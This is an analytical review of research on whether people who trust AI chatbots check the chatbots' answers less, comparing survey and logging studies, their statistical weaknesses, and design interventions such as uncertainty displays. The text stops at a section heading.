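If this finding holds outside the laboratory, improving a chatbot will change what people say about it more than how they use it. The finding doesn't show that the rise in trust caused the rise in reliance. Patton cites several studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of reliability's effect on reliance, but people may also respond to reliability directly.

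Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that reliance changed while trust stayed flat. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. They gave a first answer, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change theirs. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other half. All participants rated their trust every ten images.

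The ratings did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with people's first answer, they tended to switch to its answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. The effect was modest, and although the two groups' trends differed significantly from each other, neither trend was significant alone.

People could have switched to the aid's answer more often without noticing that the aid had improved. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are usually less sure of their wrong answers. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with many answers they are sure of. If people switched whenever they felt unsure, they would follow the better aid more often even if their opinion of it never changed.

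People don't always use automation more when it is more reliable. In a study for the US Army, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four simulated flight tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. They used it about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable, perhaps because each trial lasted only five minutes and they had little time to notice the difference.

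In a study of 17 aviators, neither their general trust in automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. With so few people, a simple correlation has to be nearly .5 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed one of .15. Use varied much more clearly with the task. The aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was high.

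There is less evidence about how one person's monitoring changes. Hergeth and colleagues found that monitoring decreased as trust increased during their driving simulator session. This fits the idea that people look less as they come to trust a system, but a driver who is getting used to a car might trust it more and monitor it less for separate reasons. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, report that neither trust nor monitoring changed over time in their study.

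Behaviour differs most when researchers compare single answers. Pak and colleagues asked people after each question how much they trusted the app and how confident they were in the answer they had chosen. People had agreed with the app on 80 per cent of the questions where their trust was higher than their confidence, and on 34 per cent of those where it was lower.

Some of that gap may arise because people gave both ratings after making their choice. Someone who has just rejected the app's suggestion is unlikely to say that they trust the app more than their own answer. To find out whether trust in a particular answer affects what people do with it, researchers would have to ask about that trust when the answer appears, before people agree, disagree or look anything up.

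## Do chatbot users who trust the answers check them less?

Two studies seem to give opposite answers. Pyae (2026) asked people how they usually use chatbots and found no detectable link between trusting the answers and checking them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded which web pages people opened while they answered questions with a chatbot's help. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look anything up.

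The two results conflict less than they seem to. People who trust chatbots more probably look up fewer answers when everyone faces the same questions, although part of this link may exist because checking changes trust. It is still unclear whether they also check less in everyday use, because Pyae's survey could easily have missed a modest link.

### What Pyae's respondents reported

Pyae recruited 153 people through online communities interested in technology. About 70 per cent were students, more than half were between 18 and 24, and two-thirds used a chatbot every day. Of the 153, 37 per cent agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, 16 per cent disagreed and 47 per cent chose the midpoint. But 67 per cent agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

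These totals show that checking without distrust is common in this group. Even if all of the 16 per cent who don't trust the answers double-check them, another 51 per cent of respondents double-check without reporting distrust. Many of those people may be undecided, though. We can be sure from the totals only that at least about 4 per cent both trust the answers and double-check them. If trust and checking are unrelated, about a quarter of respondents would do both (0.37 × 0.67).

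The correlation between trust and checking was .01, with a 95 per cent interval from −.15 to .17. Pyae concludes that trust and checking are separate processes. In this account, trust changes slowly as a person sees a chatbot succeed and fail, while checking happens in the moment. Pyae thinks that habit and the chatbot's design sustain checking.

Pyae also asked which kinds of output people always verify, and 68 per cent chose facts, 52 per cent numbers, 48 per cent work-related output and 37 per cent creative ideas. Pyae takes this breadth as a sign that checking is routine. But people who check only where they expect mistakes, or where mistakes matter, would also check facts more than ideas. Some written answers fit that explanation better. One respondent always rechecks calculations because chatbots have made mistakes in mathematics, and others mentioned invented references.

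Pyae distinguishes evaluating an output, for example by double-checking it, from intervening in it. Users intervene when they ask the chatbot to rephrase an answer, tell it that it is wrong or insist on approving its actions. People who trusted the chatbot more reported slightly more of each kind of intervention, with correlations between .19 and .23. Satisfaction with the chatbot correlated more strongly with intervening (.38 to .48) than with double-checking (.21).

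The evidence that trust and intervention go together is thin, though the link makes sense, since someone who has given up on a chatbot is unlikely to ask it for a better draft. When Pyae uses a rank correlation, which is less affected by extreme answers, the correlations between trust and intervention fall to between .12 and .14 and are no longer significant. The statements also measure different things. One of them, "I feel comfortable telling the chatbot when it's wrong", measures comfort, and someone could agree with it without ever having corrected a chatbot.

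### How much could the survey have missed?

Pyae measured trust with one statement and checking with another. People's answers to a single statement depend partly on things like their mood or how they understand "generally". This noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and it affects the correlation as follows:

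observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If Pyae's two statements each had a reliability of .6, the observed correlation would be .6 times the true one. An observed correlation of −.15, at the edge of Pyae's interval, would correspond to a true correlation of −.25. The .6 is an assumption, because nobody can calculate the reliability of a statement that people answered only once. Pyae acknowledges the problem and says the result rules out a moderate or strong negative link but does not show that trust and checking are independent.

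Even that may be too strong. Five respondents gave the same answer to all ten statements, which suggests they weren't reading them. When Pyae left them out, the correlation moved from .01 to −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. The rank correlation was −.15 and was not quite statistically significant.

Five people can make this much difference because giving the same answer to every question creates a positive correlation. Someone who ticks 1 for everything looks like a person who distrusts chatbots and never checks them. Since most respondents said they check, that combination is far from the average and raises the correlation about three times as much as ticking 5 for everything.

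Pyae describes the finding as unchanged after this screening because the correlation is still not significant. But the screened figure is probably the better estimate, and it is compatible with a much stronger link. Correcting for the same assumed reliability of .6 changes the correlation from −.12 to −.20, with an interval from −.47 to .07.

Some people who do read the statements may have a milder tendency to agree with any survey statement. Agreeing with one of Pyae's statements meant more trust and agreeing with the other meant more checking, so these people would also hide a negative link between trust and checking. A statement such as "I often use an answer without looking it up" would have helped to separate them from people who really do trust the answers and check them.

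The survey was also too small to detect a weak link reliably. If the true correlation in people's answers were −.15, a survey of 153 people would find it significant less than half the time. And if people with moderate trust check the most, as the rule for when to check predicts, a straight-line correlation would miss part of the pattern at any sample size.

### What people did when researchers recorded it

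Yazan and colleagues recruited 199 people through Prolific, with an average age of 46, and gave them six multiple-choice questions. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills people by spreading malaria, not by eating them.

Each question came with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot answered three of the six questions correctly and three incorrectly, and Yazan and colleagues randomly varied which ones it got wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened. The researchers counted other chatbots and AI search summaries as AI sources and everything else as ordinary web pages.

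Most of the 199 participants opened ordinary pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The other 54 opened them for only some questions.

After the task, participants rated four statements about AI chatbots in general, such as whether they are reliable and dependable, on a seven-point scale. The average trust score was 3.4. Yazan and colleagues modelled whether a participant would open at least one ordinary page for a given question. In their model, each standard deviation of extra trust, or about 1.15 points on the scale, divided the odds of checking by about 15 (a drop of 2.72 in log-odds).

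To turn this into a probability, we also need the model's starting value of 0.46. This applies to someone with average trust whose chatbot has a neutral style and gives wrong answers both to the current question and to the first one they saw. If t is the number of standard deviations by which a person's trust is above average, their chance of checking is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.46 − 2.72t))

| Trust score out of 7 | Log-odds | Chance that a typical participant checks | Average across participants |
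|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (low) | 3.18 | 96% | 71% |
| 3.4 (average) | 0.46 | 61% | 53% |
| 4.6 (high) | −2.26 | 9% | 34% |

The third column is for a participant who is typical in every respect except trust. The effect looks larger there than it would across a whole group, because people with the same trust varied widely in how much they checked. The last column gives the estimated average for a group that includes those differences, and there people with low trust still check about twice as often as people with high trust.

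Participants were also more likely to open ordinary pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. For someone with average trust, a difficulty rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise in the chance of checking from 61 to 70 per cent. But participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just looked it up and found conflicting answers. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

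Participants with more trust were less likely to consult other AI sources, but more likely to send further messages to the chatbot that had given the answer. Yazan and colleagues consider this a form of overreliance, because these participants used the chatbot to check its own answer.

### Did warmth and checking affect the answers?

Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, which began its answers with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants found it warmer than the neutral chatbot, but they checked its answers about as often.

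The warm style seems to have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant chose its answer 35 per cent of the time with the neutral version and 53 per cent with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because agreeing with a wrong answer does harm. However, warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right, and that effect narrowly missed significance. When the researchers combined all the answers, the effect of warmth was smaller and not significant. If warmth has an effect, it probably makes people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them especially likely to accept its mistakes.

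Participants' accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. In the statistical model that combined all the answers, a typical participant using the neutral version got 70 per cent of the questions right when the chatbot was right and 23 per cent when it was wrong. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

Trust helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out because the chatbot was wrong half of the time. If the chatbot had nearly always been right, the more trusting participants might well have scored higher overall.

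Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers wrote most of the questions so that web sources would conflict. For example, one question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela. A Wikipedia page also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so someone who looked there would have found support for the chatbot's mistake.

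The number of pages someone opens is also a poor measure of how well they check. A person who finds a good source immediately may open one page, while someone who is confused may open ten. In *Beyond checking*, a short review of research on students who use generative AI, Wei and Shang (2026) treat starting a check, doing it well and reaching the right result as separate things to measure. Yazan and colleagues' logs are a good measure of whether people start a check but provide little evidence of how well they do it.

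Visiting more AI sources did predict higher accuracy in the combined model. Roughly two extra AI pages on a question went with a rise in accuracy from 70 to 74 per cent when the chatbot was right, and from 23 to 27 per cent when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could check answers with other AI tools instead of searching the web, since chatbots can search and combine many sources quickly.

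Their further analysis gives a reason to doubt that the AI sources helped much. People who generally visited more AI sources were more accurate than people who visited fewer, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they visited more AI sources than usual. The people who use AI sources may simply be better at this sort of task.

In separate analyses, visiting AI sources was clearly linked to accuracy only when the original chatbot was right. A second AI system can reassure someone who already has a correct answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second system may often have made the same mistake, because the researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong.

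### Why the two studies disagree

We can convert Yazan and colleagues' estimate into a correlation to see how far apart the results are. In their model, differences in trust contribute a variance of about 7.4 (2.72 squared) to people's log-odds of checking, and other differences between people contribute 28.5. Trust therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total, or 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 28.5). The square root of that share gives a correlation of about −.45 between trust and a person's underlying tendency to open ordinary pages.

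If the true correlation among Pyae's respondents were also −.45 and each statement had a reliability of .6, the survey should have shown a correlation of about −.27. That is well outside Pyae's original interval but just inside the interval without the five suspect respondents. Yazan and colleagues' estimate is also uncertain, and the weakest correlation within its margin of error is about −.3. If that were the true correlation, Pyae would have observed about −.19, which is easily consistent with the results without those five respondents. Noise and careless answers could therefore account for much of the disagreement.

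Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, while Pyae asked them. People may exaggerate how much they check, but Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that self-reports and logs also differ in other ways. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described themselves as checking every answer, although 82 had opened ordinary pages for every question. Another 115 said it depended on the circumstances, more than twice the number whose use of ordinary pages varied between questions. Grouping participants by their own descriptions therefore gives quite different results from grouping them by the logs. This doesn't show that anyone misreported how often they checked, because the researchers hadn't asked about that.

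Pyae's statement also doesn't define double-checking, so someone who asks the same chatbot "are you sure?" could truthfully agree with it. In the experiment, trusting participants did more of this kind of checking and less of the other kinds. A survey that counts all kinds together could therefore find little connection between trust and checking, even if trusting people consult outside sources much less.

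A log can also record too little of the checking people do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked the references less than a quarter of the time with every system, yet their satisfaction with most systems was above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", but they measured satisfaction, not trust, and recorded only how students used the references. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, links the chatbot supplied made up 1 per cent of the ordinary pages people opened, so a log of clicks on references would have missed nearly all of the checking.

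Another difference is that Pyae asked about general habits, whereas Yazan and colleagues gave everyone the same task with the same small reward. If people who trust chatbots use them for important things and people who distrust them use them only for trivial ones, a survey could find that the more trusting people check more, as with the two online sellers.

There is some evidence that people limit their use of AI to unimportant tasks. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Some respondents said they don't need to check because they never use generative AI for anything important. These respondents may or may not distrust it, so this doesn't establish that distrustful people choose less important tasks. But it shows how someone with very little trust in a chatbot can still rarely check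 its answers.

The experiment probably also encouraged people to check more than they normally would. Participants were answering quiz questions for money, had a search button in front of them and knew that an extension was recording the pages they visited. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, 82 participants (41 per cent) opened ordinary pages for all six questions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, and only 14 said they always verify the answers.

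The samples also differ. Pyae's respondents were mostly young, technically minded students, whereas Yazan and colleagues' participants ranged in age from 19 to 78. Pyae reports no link among self-rated beginners either, but there were only about 41 of them, and in a group that small a correlation has to be stronger than about .3 to reach significance. In the experiment, most people who started the survey left after reading that they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may be less wary of technology than the public.

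Perhaps the biggest weakness of the experiment is that participants rated their trust after the task. The chatbot had been wrong about half of the questions, and the people who looked up the answers had the best chance of noticing. Suppose everyone had started with a trust score of 4. If those who checked found several mistakes and lowered their score to 3, while those who didn't check stayed at 4, the results would show that trusting people check less, even though trust had no influence on who checked.

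Yazan and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of people's existing trust because the statements are about chatbots in general. But people can easily change a general opinion after seeing a chatbot fail three times in 20 minutes. One participant said they don't think AI is trustworthy and that chatbots "were mostly wrong."

The 82 constant checkers opened ordinary pages for the first question, so mistakes they found during the task can't explain why they began to check. Participants also didn't check more as the task went on, though we would expect them to if many were losing trust and reacting to it. So something people brought to the task made them check, and existing trust is a plausible candidate. But the mistakes they found could still have lowered the trust ratings they gave afterwards, making the link between low trust and checking look stronger than it was. A researcher could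 measure this effect by asking about trust both before and after the task.

### What other recent studies add

Other recent studies of AI answers also find that trust matters, but few measure both trust and checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers with the help of a PDF or one of two automated tools. People who said they trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of .57. This is much higher than the average correlation of .15 between trust and reliance in older automation experiments, but it also measures reliance rather than checking.

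Kelley and colleagues address the question more directly, because they asked people to explain in their own words whether, why and how they check. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 per cent said they check at least sometimes. Many said they check because they distrust generative AI or know that it makes mistakes, while others said they trust it and so don't check. Some said they checked less as their trust grew. Neither Pyae nor Yazan and colleagues could observe this kind of change within one person.

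These explanations support the old assumption, but people don't always know why they do things. Someone who stopped checking because it was tedious may later say they came to trust the chatbot. A few respondents gave reasons much closer to Pyae's account, saying that everything should be double-checked whether it comes from a person or a machine. One said they always check because they are responsible for the results.

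The reasons people chose for double-checking AI answers in Warren and colleagues' survey sound less like distrust. From a list, 58.5 per cent chose ensuring accuracy for their own information and 52.2 per cent chose ensuring accuracy before sharing it with others. Fewer chose distrust of AI, which was also on the list. But someone who was certain of an answer would have no need to check it, so these people may still be checking because they do not fully trust the answers.

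Doubt about a particular answer seems to affect checking more consistently than general trust does. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 1,417 people in Germany. They varied the features of AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and recorded which answers people chose to verify. People were more likely to choose to verify an answer if they already doubted its accuracy. The researchers conclude that existing doubt drives checking more than habit does.

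Their result and Pyae's can both be true, because Pyae asked only about general trust and so could not have detected a link between doubting a particular answer and checking it.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence against habit as a reason for checking. It recorded what people chose to verify, and some might not have done the checking. More importantly, comparing answers shows what makes people check one more than another. Someone who habitually checks everything would check doubtful and believable answers alike, so their habit would not show up in the comparison.

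## Can checking be changed while trust stays the same?

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more looked up fewer answers, but the researchers asked about trust after the task, when the lookups could already have changed it. People who differ in trust also differ in experience, temperament and what they use chatbots for. A larger survey would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show what causes it.

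To test whether checking can change while trust stays the same, researchers could randomly choose half of a group to use a chatbot with a button that makes checking quicker. The two halves should start out much the same, so if people with the button check more but trust the chatbot the same amount, the button must have affected checking in some way other than by changing trust.

Such a result would show that trust isn't the only cause of checking, but not that trust has no effect. Under the rule for when to check, making a check easier can make it worthwhile for someone whose confidence hasn't changed, unless they are completely sure of the answer. To show that trust doesn't matter, researchers would have to change people's trust and find that they check just as much as before.

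### Earlier experiments

In 2000 the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in a simulated flying task. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability gives people more reason to avoid mistakes but no information about how reliable the automation is, so it is a promising way to change checking without changing trust. But error counts are only indirect evidence of checking. The researchers also attributed commission errors partly to a belief that the automation had better judgement, so they thought trust played some part.

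Later experiments changed how people use an AI system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the ingredients it had recognised. In a quarter of the photographs it failed to recognise the most important ingredient, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the picture.

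Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who had to think first. The share who chose the right ingredient was 8 per cent in the first group, 27 per cent in the second, and 49 per cent among people with no AI.

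Over all the photographs, the two groups with AI did about equally well, choosing the right ingredient 56 and 57 per cent of the time. This implies that thinking first also led people to make more mistakes when the AI was right, lowering their share of correct choices from roughly 72 to 67 per cent.

Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 among people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 3.72 among those who had to think first. Buçinca and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, although they write in their introduction that people trusted the more effective designs less. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.41 to +0.03, so trust may well have fallen. The experiment therefore can't show that people became more careful while their trust stayed the same.

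In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tried to keep trust constant while changing how much effort checking took. People had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

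In the small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. This makes sense if people compare the effort of tracing the path with the effort of solving the maze themselves, because tracing saves a lot of work only when the maze is large.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the explanations were easier to follow, and when they were paid more for correct answers. Extra pay, like accountability, makes a correct answer more valuable to people without changing how reliable the AI seems.

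To keep trust constant, Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided giving the AI a name or personality and called its answers "suggestions". They didn't tell people how accurate the AI was or, during the main task, whether their own answers were right. Trust could still have changed. People who traced a path and found that it went through a wall learned that the AI had made a mistake, and may have checked the next maze more carefully because they trusted the AI less.

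Both of these AI experiments counted how often people accepted a wrong answer, but neither recorded whether they checked. Someone can avoid a wrong answer by solving the problem alone, checking the AI's solution or guessing.

### An experiment that logged checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded both checking and confidence in the AI. In the study, 192 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. None of them worked in medicine, and nearly all had a degree. One question was whether the allergy medicine Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort. The correct answer is yes, but the chatbot's answer was no.

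The chatbot answered four of the eight questions wrongly. Participants could click the links in its answers or use a Google search panel on the same page, and the researchers logged both. They randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions, which all had the same written answers but marked the chatbot's uncertainty differently:

- The plain version had no uncertainty marking.
- The single-score version had one percentage for the whole answer.
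- The diagram version split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The shaded version coloured individual words red, with a darker red for greater uncertainty.

People with the diagram checked less than people with the plain version. They clicked links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent, and searched on 25 per cent, compared with 34. One of the paper's intervals for link clicks extends to 103 per cent, which is impossible for a share of questions, so the link figures may be average numbers of clicks. The single score and the shaded words did not significantly change either kind of checking.

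The other results were as follows:

| Version | Gave the chatbot's answer | Confidence in the chatbot's answer (out of 5) | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67% | 3.58 | 4.25 | 66% |
| Single score | 66% | 3.50 | 4.09 | 62% |
| Diagram | 67% | 3.44 | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 3.62 | 4.16 | 65% |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot significantly more often than people who saw the plain version, but did not check significantly less. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. Neither confidence in the chatbot's answers nor accuracy differed significantly between versions. Answers to a final questionnaire, on topics such as the system's competence and whether people would use it again, also did not differ significantly.

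So the diagram reduced checking without a detectable rise in confidence in the chatbot. The questions didn't use the word "trust", but confidence that the chatbot's answer is right is close to the expectation in Lee and See's definition of trust.

However, the paper contradicts itself on this point. In a further analysis, Villavicencio and colleagues report average confidence in the chatbot of 3.24 with the plain version and 3.52 with the diagram, and say the diagram raised it. If that is correct, higher trust could explain why these people checked less. The paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers support the lower figure for the diagram, because they average 3.50 for the plain version and about 3.44 for the diagram.

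Those separate figures also show that confidence in particular answers changed. With the plain version, average confidence was 4.20 when the chatbot was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. With the diagram, the averages were 3.72 and 3.15, so people were less sure of the right answers and surer of the wrong ones. They gave these ratings after they had a chance to check, so one likely reason is that people with the diagram looked up less and had less information to judge the answers by.

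Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Twelve people with the diagram explained why they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five who saw the single score and four who saw the shaded words. Some of these people said they trusted the AI, while others were satisfied because the answer seemed reliable and complete.

But the percentages in the diagram came from the same model that wrote the answers, so they were not independent evidence. The diagram also gave people more to read, yet they took no longer overall than people with the plain version. They may have spent their time on the diagram instead of the sources, whatever the percentages were.

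### Does checking change trust?

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar studied how people's trust changes after they check an AI's output. The 477 participants were told they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

Half of the versions were chatty and half were plain. Within each style, people had no way to check, a cue that did not let them check anything, a check they had to make before continuing, or a check they could skip. The Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the cue as a small warning icon. The Russian news report *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026) describes it as a button that didn't work.

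Век reports that 61 of 122 people made the check when it was optional. People who checked found the false information less credible and trusted the assistant less as a result. Just seeing the cue had almost no effect on trust.

This supports the suspicion that the link between low trust and frequent checking in Yazan and colleagues' experiment arose partly because checking lowered trust. It does not show that checking always lowers trust. Liao and Sundar tested only false information, so an accurate check could only reveal errors. If the assistant had been right about everything, people who checked might have come to trust it more.

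The best evidence that checking lowered trust comes from the group that had to check, because people who chose to click the optional button may have been more sceptical to begin with.

The chatty style raised trust because it made the assistant seem less cold and mechanical. According to Век, it did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective. If so, people's reasons for checking should have stayed the same, which would fit Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where a warm style did not change how often people checked. But McVerry reports that people found the false information more credible when the assistant was chatty, which should give them less reason to check.

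Comparing how many people used the optional check with each style would help test whether trust affects checking. But with only about 61 people per style, a difference would have to be around 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

### What moved in each experiment

| Experiment and change | Checking | Reliance or belief | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: thinking before using the AI's suggestion | Not recorded | People followed fewer wrong suggestions | No significant change | Same overall, higher when the AI was wrong |
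| Vasconcelos and colleagues: highlighted path in large mazes | Not recorded | People accepted fewer wrong exits | Meant to stay constant | Higher |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: diagram | Fewer link clicks and searches | No significant change in agreement | No significant change | No significant change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: shaded words | No significant change | People agreed with the chatbot more | No significant change | No significant change |
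| Villavicencio and colleagues: single score | No significant change | No significant change in agreement | No significant change | No significant change |
| Liao and Sundar: working check | Half checked when they could skip it | People who checked believed the false information less | Fell among people who checked | Not applicable |

Only the diagram experiment recorded a change in checking while trust stayed stable, and in that experiment people checked less. The experiments that made people more careful either did not record checking or could not show that trust stayed the same.

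### Could the ratings have missed a change in trust?

A five-point scale can miss a small rise in confidence among people who are already nearly certain. This is less of a problem in the diagram experiment, because average confidence in the chatbot was about 3.5 out of 5, which left room to rise.

Small samples are a more serious problem. With 48 people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more in a single questionnaire score, so the lack of differences in the final questionnaire is weak evidence that trust stayed the same.

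The ratings of individual answers are better evidence because each person gave eight of them. By the paper's main figures, confidence in the chatbot was 0.14 points lower with the diagram than with the plain version, with an interval from about −0.34 to +0.07. Noisy ratings widen this interval, but they don't shrink the average difference the way they would shrink a correlation.

We estimate that trust would have had to rise by about half a standard deviation to explain the fall in checking. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, an extra standard deviation of trust went with a drop of about 19 percentage points in the chance of checking, and the diagram reduced searches by about 10 points. Judging from the width of the paper's intervals, half a standard deviation is about a quarter of a point on the confidence scale, well above the interval's upper limit of 0.07.

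This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and measured trust differently. But if checking lowered trust in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the effect of trust on checking is smaller than 19 points, and the diagram would have had to raise trust even more.

The main figures make it unlikely that a small, unnoticed rise in trust explains the result. But in the further analysis, confidence rose by 0.28 points, which is about enough to explain the fall in searches. Whether this experiment separates checking from trust therefore depends on which figures are right.

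The timing of the ratings also leaves some doubt, because people gave them after they had the chance to check. The diagram might have raised people's confidence at first, so that they didn't look anything up, and then lowered it again as they read the arguments against the claim. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask people how confident they are before they can check.

### Making checks cheaper or raising trust

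Designers can probably make people more careful with a system without making them distrust it. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more, although the higher pay gave them no information about the AI. The same experiments suggest that making answers easier to check will help most when it saves a lot of work. For example, a link to the exact sentence that supports an answer is more likely to help than a link to a 40-page report.

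A feature meant to help people check can also reduce checking. The diagram gave people more information about the chatbot's uncertainty, and they looked at fewer outside sources. CNTI's interviewees similarly took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. So designers need to test whether people open independent sources, because people may like a feature that makes them feel they have already checked.

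Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers lists explanations, statements of uncertainty and designs that make people think first as possible ways to reduce overreliance. Designers could also require a check, as Liao and Sundar did, to reach the half of users who skip an optional one. But if a chatbot is wrong 2 per cent of the time, 49 out of 50 required checks will be on correct answers, so people may start clicking through the checks without reading. Requiring a check makes more sense for a few high-stakes answers, such as drug doses, than for everything the chatbot writes.

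Raising trust solves a different problem, which is that some people ignore good answers or spend time checking answers that are almost certainly right. A designer can raise trust by making the chatbot more accurate, and people can sensibly check less as a result. Making it chattier may also raise trust, but its answers will contain as many mistakes as before, so users will have just as much reason to check them.

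## Is routine checking a habit?

Pyae suggests that people who trust a chatbot keep checking its answers largely out of habit. In ordinary speech a habit is anything someone does often, and two-thirds of Pyae's respondents said they double-check. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, so doing something often is not enough. A pharmacist who reads every label twice because she is afraid of a mix-up would presumably stop if she no longer feared one, but if she did it out of habit, she would carry on for a while anyway.

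Psychologists have ways to tell these two cases apart, but nobody seems to have tried them on people who check AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from airline pilots, who must make the same checks on every flight, and from programmers who supervise AI agents. People in both groups sometimes seem to have approved things without looking.

### What makes an action a habit

In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) define habits as "learned dispositions to repeat past responses". Features of the situation trigger these responses, such as a place, a person or the action just before. One of their examples is buying a newspaper every morning with coffee. At first the buyer wants the news, or something to pass the time. After enough mornings, ordering the coffee makes them reach for the paper, whether or not they want to read it.

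Habits form slowly and hardly weaken when a person's current goals change. Some of Wood and Neal's evidence comes from rats that learned to press a bar for food. Experimenters then made the rats stop wanting the food, by letting them eat until they were full or by pairing it with a toxin. Rats that had only just learned to press the bar soon stopped, but those with enough practice kept pressing at first.

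Researchers can study habits in people by observing what happens when the cue changes. *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) followed students who moved to a new university. Everyday habits such as reading the newspaper broke down when the move changed the setting in which students did them, and the students' intentions could not explain the change.

The usual questionnaire for measuring habit is the Self-Report Habit Index, a set of 12 statements that Verplanken and Orbell introduced in *Reflections on past behavior*. The statements cover how often people do something, how automatic it feels and how typical of themselves they think it is. In *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012) object to the statements about frequency, because researchers testing whether habit makes people do something often can't also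 count doing it often as a sign of habit.

Gardner and colleagues kept four statements, which seven psychologists had judged to be about automaticity. People rate whether the behaviour is something they do "automatically", "without thinking" or "without having to consciously remember", and whether they start before they realise they are doing it. (This does ask people to notice what they do without noticing.)

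Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009) used the index to track habits as they formed. They asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day in the same situation, such as after breakfast, and to fill in the index daily for 12 weeks. For 62 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, automaticity followed a curve that levelled off.

### How to tell whether people check AI answers out of habit

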